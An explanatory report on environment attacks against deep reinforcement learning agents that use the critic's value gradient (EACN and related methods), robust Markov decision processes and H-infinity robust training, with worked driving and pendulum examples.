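# Environment attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents using critic networks, and their use in robustness training

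## Agents, critics and attacks on the environment

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The network, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have applied the technique to games, robots, driving and energy management. Agents often perform well in the simulator where they trained but much worse when conditions change, sometimes even when the change is small.

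In an environment attack, an attacker changes an agent's surroundings to reduce its reward. On a simulated motorway, for example, the attacker might move a neighbouring car a few metres closer. Developers use such attacks to see how an agent fails. They also train agents under attack, hoping the agents will then cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Damaging changes are hard to find because most small changes have very little effect. Many agents have a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) proposed using the critic's derivative to find a damaging change, a method they named Environment Attack based on the Critic Network (EACN).

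### States, policies and critics

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward r for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In HighwayEnv, a driving simulator that Schott and colleagues used, the agent steers one car through traffic on a four-lane motorway. It observes its own speed and position across the road, and the relative positions and speeds of the nearest cars. It can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Driving faster earns it more reward, and a collision ends the episode.

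A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. A collision lowers the return even if it carries no penalty of its own, because the agent misses the rewards it would have received afterwards.

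Two functions describe how good a situation is. V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. Q(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in s and follows π from then on. V obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Both functions depend on the agent's policy. For example, a narrow gap between two lorries may have a high V under a skilled policy but a low V under a clumsy one.

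Actor-critic methods learn an approximation of V or Q alongside the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used in the EACN experiments, trains two networks. The actor takes an observation x and outputs a probability for each action. The critic takes the same observation and outputs a single number, its estimate of V. During training, the agent acts for a while, and then the learning algorithm compares the rewards that followed each state with the critic's prediction. The algorithm uses the error to correct the critic and to update the actor, so that actions become more likely if they led to more reward than predicted and less likely if they led to less.

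A trained agent does not need its critic to act. The program feeds an observation to the actor and samples an action from the probabilities it outputs. A developer who trained the agent therefore already has a network that rates situations by their expected return, without having to train another one. An outsider who has obtained only the deployed policy does not have the critic, which affects how realistic the attack is as a threat. For agents trained by methods without a critic, Schott and colleagues suggest adding one and training it on the agent's own experience.

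### From fooling a classifier to harming an agent

The idea of attacking a network through its derivative comes from image classification. Training a classifier f means adjusting its weights so that a loss L(f(x), y), which measures how far the output is from the correct label y, goes down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input x so that the loss goes up. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which takes a single step:

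x′ = x + δ, with δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking only the sign of each number moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the perturbation δ stays within a budget that limits the largest change to any pixel to ε. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Because an image has many thousands of pixels, this sum can be large even when each term is tiny, which helps to explain how a change too faint to see can alter the label. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ instead, the best single step is ε∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖, which keeps the gradient's proportions. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) call gradient attacks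 the greatest threat to neural networks when the attacker can inspect the model.

Applying this to an agent requires deciding what the loss should be. A classifier has failed as soon as its label is wrong, but an agent that picks an unusual action may lose nothing. Changing lanes on an empty road may be harmless, while a small perturbation in dense traffic may leave the car boxed in and cause a crash several seconds later. Each perturbation changes the states that follow, and the next perturbation then acts on those states. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) treats this compounding as the central difference between attacks on classifiers and attacks on agents. It describes the harm from an attack on an agent as long-term and dependent on the agent's state. The natural quantity for an attack to reduce is therefore the expected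 return, which V estimates.

Attack strength is also harder to judge when perturbations compound. A norm bound on changes to an image keeps it recognisable reasonably well, but no similar bound guarantees that a driving task remains possible after a hundred perturbations in a row. An agent that can never succeed receives no useful training signal.

### False observations and changed surroundings

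Suppose the agent's car follows another at a distance of 30 metres. An observation attack changes the sensor reading to 20 metres, but the real gap is still 30. The false reading affects what happens next only if it changes the agent's action, for example by making it brake. An environment attack reduces the real gap to 20 metres, and the sensor reading is correct. The agent then has 10 metres less room, whatever it does.

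Let x be the agent's observation of state s. Under an observation attack, the agent draws its action from π(· | x + δ), but the next state still comes from P(· | s, a) because the true state s is unchanged. An environment attack on the state first replaces s with s + δ. The agent observes the changed state accurately, and the next state comes from P(· | s + δ, a). Schott and colleagues conclude in their survey that an altered observation affects the future only by changing the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics at a single step affect the whole future of the episode.

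The terminology in the literature can be misleading. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "state perturbation" for an attack in which the attacker shows the agent a false state within distance ε of the true one. The attacker does not change the true state, and the environment transitions from it according to the action the agent chose. This report calls this an observation attack. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) is more explicit and defines its adversary as able to alter observations but not the true state.

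False observations model a faulty or tampered sensor, while changes to the environment model an unfamiliar situation or a simulator that gets the world slightly wrong. An attacker who can intercept the agent's input can add numbers to it, but changing the environment, for example by moving a car, requires control over the simulator. The result must also be a possible state of the world, so two cars cannot occupy the same stretch of road. Schott and colleagues impose this condition in EACN, but allow states that the simulator would never have reached by itself.

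An environment attack can change the state, the transitions or physical parameters. An attack on the state might change the position of the car ahead. If this happens between two decisions, the agent sees the new position before it acts, but if it happens after the agent has decided and before the action takes effect, the agent acts on outdated information. An attack on the transitions changes what follows from a given state and action. For example, neighbouring cars might accelerate during the agent's lane change, so that it ends beside another vehicle instead of in open road. An attack on physical parameters, such as friction or mass, also changes the transitions, but it shifts them everywhere in a coordinated way. Lower friction, for example, makes the road more slippery in every bend.

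Some classifications group these attacks differently. The survey counts changed actions as attacks on the dynamics, because shifting a steering command by a few degrees changes the command's effect. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as separate targets.

### Testing, training and the worst case

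Developers can use an environment attack for testing or for adversarial training. In testing, they run the attack with a given budget ε against a trained agent and measure how far the return falls. In adversarial training, the agent learns, or continues to learn, while the attack is running.

Adversarial training is meant for a developer who has a nominal environment, usually a simulator, and wants an agent that works in a target environment that is not available for training. Robots, for example, meet friction and motor responses that differ from the simulation, and cars meet denser traffic. Schott and colleagues reject starting the agent in states drawn at random from everything the simulator can represent, because that space is too large and most of it is unrealistic. Another common technique, domain randomization, draws parameters such as friction and mass at random in each training run.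 An attack instead searches near the situations that the agent reaches and picks the harmful ones. Training on these situations is not guaranteed to help in the target environment, so its effect there has to be tested.

The formal version of "prepare for the worst" is the robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single transition function P by an uncertainty set U of transition functions, any of which might turn out to be the real one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, motivates the set with limited data: if someone has estimated P from a finite record, U can hold every P within the error bars. For an attack, U holds every environment that the attacker can produce within the budget. Writing J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under P, the objective is

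max over π of ( min over P in U of J(π, P) )

The inner part is the testing problem of finding the environment in which a fixed policy earns the least reward. The outer part, which adversarial training aims to solve, is to find the policy with the best worst-case result. In papers that use costs instead of rewards, the same objective is a min-max.

The objective describes a two-player zero-sum game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent, often called Nature, chooses the environment. A small example from Grand-Clément, recast here with doors, shows how much the rules of the game matter. An agent stands before two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1, the other to a room with no reward, and both rooms lead back to the start. U contains two environments, one where the left door leads to the reward and one where the right door does.

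With γ = 0.9, an agent that always finds the good room earns a return of about 4.7. A policy that always opens the left door earns about 4.7 in one environment and zero in the other. Choosing a door by coin toss at every visit earns about 2.4 in both, and no policy without memory can guarantee more. A policy that tosses a coin only on the first visit, remembers which room it found and then always opens the good door earns about 4.3 in both.

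That last policy relies on Nature fixing the doors before the start. If Nature can swap them before each visit, memory does not help and the guarantee drops back to 2.4. An attack that computes a new perturbation at every step can likewise change the environment during an episode. If an attack instead sets the road's friction once per episode, the agent can in principle learn during the episode what kind of road it is on.

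Solving the game exactly is hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof that, for a general uncertainty set, even the inner problem of finding the worst environment for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The usual remedy is to assume that Nature chooses separately for each pair of state and action. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by building its uncertainty set as a product of independent sets. Under this assumption, and with finitely many states and actions, methods that work backward through the Bellman equation apply again, and the problem becomes a kind of stochastic game that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s.

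This assumption, known as rectangularity, lets nature make the road slippery when the agent brakes and grippy when it swerves, a combination that no actual road offers. In their 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues note that rectangular sets usually produce very hard attacks and sometimes impossible tasks, which lead to overcautious policies. Schott and colleagues also point out in their survey that if the set U is extremely large, the agent has to do equally well in every conceivable environment, and training ends in a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random.

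Deep reinforcement learning involves too many states to enumerate, so in practice the inner minimum must be approximated. One approach trains an adversary, a second agent whose reward is the negative of the first agent's. EACN instead takes one gradient step on the critic that training has already produced, so it needs no second agent.

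## How the attack is computed from the critic

EACN changes the simulated world slightly before each of the agent's decisions. Schott and colleagues compute each change in two stages. They use the critic's gradient to find a target observation that the critic rates lower than the real one, and then put the simulator into a state that would produce roughly that observation. One attack works like this:

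1. The program reads the observation x of the current state s.
2. It feeds x to the critic and computes the value gradient ∇V(x), which contains one number for each entry of x.
3. It sets the perturbation to δ = −ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖.
4. It adds the perturbation to the observation, which gives the target x′ = x + δ.
5. A function M, the environment modifier, takes s and x′ and sets the simulator to a valid state s′ = M(s, x′) whose observation is close to x′.

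The double bars stand for Euclidean length, so δ has length ε in every state. The program computes ∇V(x) with the backpropagation routine that trains the critic, but differentiates with respect to the input instead of the weights. The agent then continues from s′, and the program repeats the calculation at the next state.

According to the survey by Schott and colleagues, an attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the critic. They count a backward pass as about two forward passes, so an attack takes about as much computation as evaluating the critic three times. A learned adversary needs only one forward pass per attack, but it has to be trained first. In the EACN experiments, training took a million simulation steps, or about three million forward passes by the same count. If the networks are equally large, the adversary takes less computation overall only after 1.5 million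 attacks. By then, the agent may have changed so much that the adversary needs retraining.

### Why the perturbation points against the gradient

For a small perturbation, the critic's output changes by approximately the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation:

V(x + δ) ≈ V(x) + ∇V(x) · δ

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths. For every δ no longer than ε, this means

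∇V(x) · δ ≥ −‖∇V(x)‖ ‖δ‖ ≥ −ε ‖∇V(x)‖

The two sides are equal only if δ points exactly against the gradient and uses the whole budget, as the EACN perturbation does. Its predicted fall in V is ε‖∇V(x)‖, the largest possible within the budget.

Take an invented example in which the agent observes two things, the gap to the car in front in units of 100 m and the speed at which it is closing that gap in units of 40 m/s. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), so V rises with the gap and falls with the closing speed. The gradient's length is 5. With ε = 0.05, the perturbation is

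δ = −0.05 × (3, −4) / 5 = (−0.03, +0.04)

In physical terms, the car in front is 3 m nearer and the agent closes on it 1.6 m/s faster. The predicted fall in V is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Using the whole budget on the gap would bring the car 5 m nearer, but the predicted fall would be only 0.15. Using it all on speed would add 2 m/s to the closing speed, with a predicted fall of 0.20.

The attack's advantage over random perturbations grows with the number of inputs. The HighwayEnv simulator gives the agent 25 inputs by default, five features for each of five vehicles, according to the code published by its maintainer, Farama. At that size, a random perturbation of length ε typically changes V by about a fifth as much as the best one, and it raises V as often as it lowers it.

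### The choice of units changes the attack

If we instead measure the closing speed in units of 20 m/s and change nothing else, the critic is still the same function of physical distance and speed. But one unit of speed is now half as large, so V changes half as much per unit. The gradient becomes (3, −2), its length is about 3.61, and the perturbation is about (−0.042, +0.028). This puts the car in front 4.2 m nearer and raises the closing speed by only 0.55 m/s. The predicted fall in V shrinks from 0.25 to 0.18.

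The attacks differ, even though the agent, the road and ε are the same in both versions, because the unit affects the result twice. A smaller unit makes the gradient entry smaller, so the attack changes that feature's value less, and a given change in the value is also a smaller physical change. If a feature has unit c and V changes by v per metre or per metre per second, the physical change is −εc²v/‖∇V‖. Halving the speed unit therefore cuts the change in speed to a quarter, relative to the change in the gap.

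Designers usually pick these units to make training run smoothly, with no attack in mind. An example configuration in Farama's HighwayEnv documentation maps positions between −100 and 100 m, and speeds between −20 and 20 m/s, onto the range from −1 to 1. A budget of ε = 0.05 would then allow a position shift of 5 m along the road or across it. A 5 m shift is modest along a motorway, but sideways it is more than the width of a lane. Two experiments with the same ε can therefore have very different attacks if their scaling differs.

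Replacing the normalised gradient with its sign, as in the fast gradient sign method, removes part of the problem. Each feature then moves by ε times its own unit, so redefining the unit of speed no longer makes the gap shrink further. In the example, the perturbation becomes (−0.05, +0.05), which is 5 m and 2 m/s with the original units, and 5 m and 1 m/s with the smaller speed unit. A developer can choose each feature's unit so that ε corresponds to a plausible error, for example 5 m of distance but only half a metre of lateral position.

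### Using the actor's gradient instead

An attacker can also take the gradient from the actor. In this variant, Environment Attack based on the Actor Network (EAAN), Schott and colleagues move the environment towards a state in which the agent is less sure what to do. Let d be the dominant action, the one that the actor rates highest in x, and let Πₐ(x) be the actor's output for action a. The attack computes a vector H with one entry for each input xᵢ:

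Hᵢ = Σ over a ≠ d of ∂Πₐ(x)/∂xᵢ − ∂Π_d(x)/∂xᵢ

It then sets δ = εH/‖H‖ and passes x + δ to M as before. This formula has no minus sign because H already points in the direction that favors the other actions over the dominant one.

Schott and colleagues describe Π both as the actor's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and as the probabilities themselves, and the two definitions give different attacks. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other actions together gain what the dominant one loses, and H is −2∇Π_d. Logits have no fixed sum, so in HighwayEnv, which has five actions, H can point towards observations that raise all five scores equally, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. FlappyBird, the other environment in the EACN experiments, has only two actions, so equal increases cancel out in H.

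A more basic weakness of EAAN is that an uncertain agent may be perfectly safe. On an empty road, staying in lane and moving left might both have a Q of 10. If EAAN makes an agent that was 99% sure of staying in lane choose evenly between the two, V is still 10. Behind a lorry that has started to brake hard, the agent might be 99% sure that it should slow down, because slowing down has a Q of 3 and everything else has a Q of 0. V is then about 3. EAAN would make the agent hesitate on the empty road, while EACN would steer it towards the situation behind the lorry, where V is lower. Schott and colleagues report in their survey that EAAN usually produces simple oscillations, such as alternating left and right turns, without much effect on the agent's overall behaviour.

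A little calculus makes the difference precise. V is the average of Q over the agent's actions, V(x) = Σ π(a | x) Q(x, a), where x can stand for the state because the agent observes everything. The product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇V(x) = Σ Q(x, a) ∇π(a | x) + Σ π(a | x) ∇Q(x, a)

The left-hand sum (the decision term) measures the loss from choosing different actions. The right-hand sum (the situation term) measures how much worse the outcome gets if the agent keeps choosing as before. EAAN uses ∇π without weighting it by Q, so it cannot distinguish a harmful change in the agent's choices from a harmless one. It also leaves out the situation term.

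### Attacking the observation with the same gradients

An attacker can show x′ to the agent instead of passing it to M, leaving the simulator unchanged. This gives two observation attacks, which Schott and colleagues compared with EACN.

| Source of the gradient | Change to the environment | Change to the observation only |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: make the preferred action less likely | EAAN | OAAN (Observation Attack based on the Actor Network) |
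| Critic: lower the predicted return | EACN | OACN (Observation Attack based on the Critic Network) |

The critic's gradient is partly wrong for OACN. A false observation can hurt the agent only by changing the action it chooses, so only the decision term describes the damage. The gradient also contains the situation term, which measures the effect of actually changing the environment, and OACN doesn't do that. OACN therefore searches for an observation that seems dangerous, but the agent may do nothing worse in response than brake unnecessarily. Consistent with this argument, Schott and colleagues found in HighwayEnv that the critic gave the stronger attack on the environment and the actor gave the stronger attack on observations.

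Earlier work used value functions in a way better suited to attacking observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take its worst action, the one with the lowest Q. The attacker changes only the observation, within a Euclidean distance limit, and uses Q to choose which action to induce.

The decomposition also shows that EACN's timing matters. The full gradient of V is correct only if M changes the state before the agent observes it. In the version that the survey illustrates, M changes the state after the agent has chosen its action, so only the situation term applies. The attack still works if the situation term dominates, but −∇V is no longer the best direction, even with a perfect critic.

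### From an observation to a state of the simulator

M must turn x′, a list of numbers, into an environment state. In the motorway example, the gap in x′ is 3 m shorter and the closing speed is 1.6 m/s higher. M produces these values by moving the car in front 3 m closer to the agent's car and lowering its speed by 1.6 m/s, without changing the agent's own car. M also receives the current state s, so it can leave everything not represented in x′ unchanged.

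This requires write access to the simulator. In HighwayEnv, the program has to set the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and in FlappyBird, where a bird flies through gaps between obstacles, it has to move the obstacles up or down. The survey calls such controls levers, and a learned adversary that disturbs states or transitions needs them too. Attacks on actions do not, because anyone who can intercept an action can change it. One of these, the myopic action space attack, also uses a critic instead of training an adversary. It changes the action a by −ε∇ₐQ(x, a), but it can only cause damage that the agent could have caused by choosing a different action.

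EACN also requires a map M between the entries of the observation and the parts of the environment that can be changed. Schott and colleagues consider only environments where the two correspond one to one, and they assume that different states always produce different observations. They leave more complicated versions of M, possibly learned from experience, to future work. The developer needs M only in the simulator, so the trained agent can run in an environment that nobody can edit.

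The attack cannot change some entries of the observation. For example, the agent observes its own speed, but the attack in HighwayEnv changes only the other cars. Suppose the motorway example has the agent's own speed as a third feature, with a gradient of 12. The full gradient (3, −4, 12) has length 13. If the program computes δ from all three entries and M then ignores the third, the car in front moves only 1.2 m nearer and the predicted fall is 0.10. If the program instead sets the third entry to zero before dividing by the length, the attack is again 3 m and 1.6 m/s, with a predicted fall of 0.25. Without this step, the attack would look weak because most of its budget went to a feature it could not change.

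An attacker who cannot read the agent's critic can fit a new one by watching the agent and recording its rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) trains a separate Q network for an attack called Robust Sarsa, and notes that observing the agent and its environment is enough to learn this network.

Researchers who attack software classifiers call the difficulty of building M the inverse feature mapping problem. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) describes it for programs that compare pieces of compiled code, where gradient descent can produce a feature vector that no piece of code has. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) notes that changing a real object often also changes features that the attacker wanted to leave alone. A driving agent could have the same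 problem if it observed the gap, the closing speed and the time to collision. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so no state has a shorter gap with the other two unchanged.

Small mismatches are tolerable. Let e be the difference between the observation that M actually produces and the target x′. The predicted change in V is then

∇V(x) · (δ + e) ≤ −(ε − ‖e‖) ‖∇V(x)‖

As long as the mismatch e is shorter than the budget ε, the attack still lowers V to a first approximation. A mismatch half as long as the budget can reduce the predicted damage by at most half. If e is longer than ε, the attack may help the agent.

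### Where the calculation breaks down

The computation relies on V being nearly linear over a distance of ε. For example, a car in the next lane may be slightly ahead of the agent. Moving it back by 10 m puts it alongside and blocks a lane change, but moving it back by 30 m leaves it safely behind, so the value falls and then rises again. Suppose V changes by −5ε + 25ε² along the direction of the attack. At ε = 0.05, the first-order prediction is a fall of 0.25 and the actual fall is 0.19. At ε = 0.1, the prediction is 0.5 and the actual fall is 0.25. At ε = 0.2, the prediction is 1, but V is unchanged.

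An attacker can handle curvature by taking several short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. According to the survey, projected gradient descent, the standard method of this kind for classifiers, takes tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes. EACN can use such a method because M needs only an x′, however it was found. The simulator does not have to run between steps. The extra steps lower the critic's output further, but this helps only where the critic is accurate.

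Flat regions cause a different problem. On an empty road, moving a distant car hardly affects V, so the gradient is tiny and its direction may mostly reflect noise in the critic. Dividing by ‖∇V‖ still scales the perturbation to length ε, even though its predicted effect is almost zero. If the gradient is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. In their 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues choose the size of each perturbation separately from its direction.

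Some features cannot change gradually. The default observation in HighwayEnv includes a presence flag, which is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for an empty row. The gradient step changes the flag like any other number, so x′ might contain a presence of 0.97. M can only keep the car or delete it, and deleting it is a change of length 1, which is twenty times a budget of 0.05.

The order of the rows also matters. Farama's default lists nearer vehicles first. Two cars might be 30 and 31 m ahead in different lanes, one pulling away from the agent at 5 m/s and the other approaching at 5 m/s. If the attack moves the second car 2 m nearer, the two rows swap. With speeds in units of 20 m/s, each speed entry changes by 0.5, and the mismatch e has a length of about 0.7. The traffic has barely changed, but the critic's linear prediction no longer applies to the observation it receives.

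When the possible changes are discrete, an attacker can list them instead. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) does this in Overcooked, a game in which the agent cooks and serves onion soup. The attack puts onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions into an empty pot, before the game starts. The budget is the number of placements. Like EAAN, the attack uses the actor's gradient. For each placement, it multiplies the gradient by the resulting change in the observation and sums the products over recorded games, which estimates how much probability the agent's usual actions would lose. It then combines the placements with the largest estimates.

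Every option on the list is a real kitchen, so the attacker doesn't need to find an inverse map. But putting an onion on a counter changes an entry from 0 to 1, and the slope at 0 may poorly predict the effect of the whole change. An attacker with a critic could evaluate V on each changed observation instead of using the gradient, which takes one forward pass per option.

Agents that see through a camera are the hardest case for M. Images suit observation attacks well because altered pixels are easy to write into the agent's input. In an environment attack, however, x′ would be a picture in which thousands of pixels are slightly brighter or darker, and almost certainly no arrangement of cars would produce it. The attacker therefore has to move the cars first, then render the new scene and compute the critic's value for it.

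Physical limits can also prevent M from applying the computed δ, even when every feature is continuous. If the car in front is only 2 m away, M cannot move it 3 m nearer and has to make a smaller or different change. A series of valid states can also add up to an impossible event. A car that moves back 3 m at every decision has jumped 30 m after ten, although each position by itself was ordinary. Wang and Liu rule this out by changing the environment only once, before the episode starts, and allowing only states that the agent could have reached from the normal starting position.

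## Worst-case disturbances derived from control theory

EACN moves the state by a finite distance, so its direction is only approximately the worst one. Control engineers study a version of the problem in which the disturbance acts continuously, like wind on a drone. The state then drifts instead of jumping, which removes the approximation error. The agent and the disturbance play a differential game, in which both act at every instant and together determine how fast the state changes. The value gradient gives the worst disturbance in this game too, and the same calculation covers disturbances to motor commands and physical parameters.

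### A disturbance that pays for its size

Morimoto and Doya (2005), who had presented an earlier version at a conference in 2000, brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted agents to cope with errors in the model used for training. If a real pendulum is heavier than the simulated one, it accelerates differently, as if the simulated one had been given an extra push. Adding random noise to the simulator prepares an agent poorly for such errors, because noise largely averages out, while the push from a wrong weight depends on the pendulum's position and recurs in the same places.

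H-infinity control, the branch of control theory that they drew on, prepares for the worst push. Let z be the error that the controller should keep small, such as the pendulum's angle from upright, and let δ be the disturbance. If the system starts at rest, the controller must ensure that for every possible δ

∫ ‖z‖² dt ≤ κ² ∫ ‖δ‖² dt

The number κ is an upper bound on how much the system amplifies a disturbance into an error. A wrong model turns that error back into a new disturbance, so errors could grow around the loop. According to the small gain theorem, the system stays stable if the model error amplifies by less than 1/κ. A controller with κ = 2 tolerates any stable model error that amplifies by less than 0.5, and a smaller κ allows larger model errors.

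If we move both integrals to one side, the condition becomes a game over ∫ (‖z‖² − κ²‖δ‖²) dt. The controller minimizes this quantity and the disturbance maximizes it, with a penalty of κ² for each unit of the disturbance's squared size. Morimoto and Doya replaced −‖z‖² with an ordinary reward r and discounted the future, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The agent then maximizes the discounted total of r + κ²‖δ‖², and the disturbance minimizes it.

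To find the worst disturbance, they assume that the state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u + C(x)δ

Here x is the state, which the agent observes in full, and u is the agent's action, for example a motor torque. The function f describes what the system does by itself, and the matrices B and C describe how the action and the disturbance affect it. At any instant, δ adds κ²‖δ‖² to the reward and ∇V · Cδ to the rate at which V changes. The sum is smallest where its derivative, 2κ²δ + Cᵀ∇V, is zero, which gives

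δ = −(1/(2κ²)) C(x)ᵀ ∇V(x)

If the reward includes a penalty of uᵀRu for the agent's action u, the same calculation gives the agent's best action as u = ½R⁻¹B(x)ᵀ∇V(x). The agent uses the gradient ∇V(x) to increase V, while the disturbance uses it to decrease V.

Unlike EACN, this formula does not divide by the gradient's length. Where V is nearly flat, the disturbance is close to zero because the penalty for a larger one would outweigh the damage it causes. Where V is steep, the disturbance can be very large. The designer controls the size only indirectly, by setting the penalty.

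### Swinging up a heavier pendulum

Morimoto and Doya first checked the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are almost linear and control theory has an exact solution. With κ = 2, the learned value function converged to that solution. They then trained an agent to swing a pendulum up from below and hold it upright. The training pendulum weighed 1 kg, was 1 m long and had a friction coefficient of 0.01.

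Morimoto and Doya set κ to 0.22 for this task, so the penalty was 0.048δ² for the disturbance and 0.04u² for the agent. By the two formulas above, the disturbance cancels about 83% of the agent's torque at every moment. At κ = 0.2 it would cancel all of it, which may explain their warning that the game has no solution if κ is too small.

On the training pendulum, the robust agent needed more swings than a standard agent trained without disturbances. When the weight was increased to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, the robust agent still got the pendulum up, but the standard agent failed. In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto also varied κ and recorded the heaviest pendulum each agent could raise and stabilize. The standard agent managed 1.70 kg, while robust agents managed 1.76 kg with κ = 0.6, 2.00 kg with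 κ = 0.5 and 2.50 kg with κ = 0.4. Penalizing the disturbance less in training, by lowering κ, gave more robustness, as H-infinity theory predicts.

In a harder test in the thesis, this robustness came with a lower success rate at the original friction. A simulated robot with three links and two joints had to stand up from lying down. After standard training, it succeeded in 27 of 100 attempts, but in only 11 when Morimoto raised the friction in its hip from 0.5 to 3.0. After training with disturbances, it succeeded in 17 of 100 attempts under either friction. The standard robot's drop from 27 to 11 is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 17 and 11 could well be. The test is therefore better evidence that the robust robot performed consistently than that it outperformed the standard one under high friction.

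The standing robot used a second method, the actor-disturber-critic, in which another network learns the disturbance by trial and error. This method needs no formula for f, B or C, but it has to train an adversary instead of computing the disturbance directly from the gradient. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation and Its Application to Quadrotor Control* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning on the same H-infinity game between a user and an adversary, and trains deep networks to control a four-rotor drone.

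### From a price to a fixed budget

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, limited the disturbance with a fixed bound instead of a penalty. They derived the worst disturbance for four places where a simulator can be wrong, and used the result to build an algorithm called robust fitted value iteration (rFVI).

The derivation requires control-affine dynamics, which means that the action enters linearly:

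ẋ = f(x; θ) + B(x; θ)u

Doubling the torque doubles its effect, although f and B can depend on the state in complicated ways. The vector θ contains physical parameters such as masses and lengths. The reward must be a state term minus an action penalty, q(x) − g(u), and g must be strictly convex so that there is a single best action. Many robots satisfy these conditions.

Suppose an adversary adds δ to the right-hand side of this equation, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Over a short time Δt, the value of a state is the reward collected plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

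V(x) = max over u, min over δ of [ (q(x) − g(u))Δt + e^(−ρΔt) V(x + ẋΔt) ]

The factor e^(−ρΔt) does the job of γ, with ρ as the discount rate. A Taylor expansion replaces the last V by V(x) + ∇V(x) · ẋΔt plus terms of order Δt², and e^(−ρΔt) is approximately 1 − ρΔt. Subtract V(x) from both sides, divide by Δt and let Δt shrink to zero. The terms that describe the curvature of V still contain a factor Δt, so they vanish, leaving

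ρV(x) = max over u, min over δ of [ q(x) − g(u) + ∇V(x) · (f(x; θ) + B(x; θ)u + δ) ]

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation for a game in continuous time. The disturbance appears only in the product ∇V · δ. By the same argument as for EACN, the minimum is

δ = −ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

The formula is the same as EACN's, but it is exact here because δ is now a speed. At 500 simulation steps per second, the rate Lutter and colleagues used, a disturbance with ε = 1 moves the state by only 0.002 per step, and V is almost linear over that distance.

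The proof also assumes that V is the value of the game, in which the disturbance continues forever and the agent plays its best response. A critic trained on an undisturbed agent instead estimates the return if nothing disturbs the agent from now on. Its gradient gives the worst direction for a single small perturbation with no further attack. Repeating that calculation at every step may still do a lot of damage, but the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting sequence is the worst possible.

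Lutter and colleagues solve the constrained minimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which penalizes exceeding the budget. Setting the derivative of ∇V · δ + λ(‖δ‖² − ε²) with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −∇V/(2λ), and the disturbance uses the whole budget when λ = ‖∇V‖/(2ε). This is Morimoto and Doya's disturbance with λ in place of κ², for the case where C is the identity matrix. A fixed budget is therefore equivalent to a penalty weight that varies from state to state, high where V is steep and low where V is flat, so that the disturbance always has length ε.

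### Disturbing the state, action, observation or parameters

The other three cases need one more step because the disturbance affects V only through the dynamics. Let z now be the vector of sensitivities, whose entries are the rates at which ∇V · ẋ changes with each entry of δ. By the chain rule, z = (∂ẋ/∂δ)ᵀ∇V.

| Disturbance | Disturbed dynamics | Sensitivity z | Limit used | Worst δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
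| State | f(x; θ) + B(x; θ)u + δ | ∇V | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | −εz/‖z‖ |
| Action | f(x; θ) + B(x; θ)(u + δ) | Bᵀ∇V | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | −εz/‖z‖ |
| Observation | f(x + δ; θ) + B(x + δ; θ)u | (∂f/∂x + (∂B/∂x)u)ᵀ∇V | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | −εz/‖z‖ |
| Parameters | f(x; θ + δ) + B(x; θ + δ)u | (∂f/∂θ + (∂B/∂θ)u)ᵀ∇V | a range for each parameter | lower end of the range if z is positive, upper end if negative |

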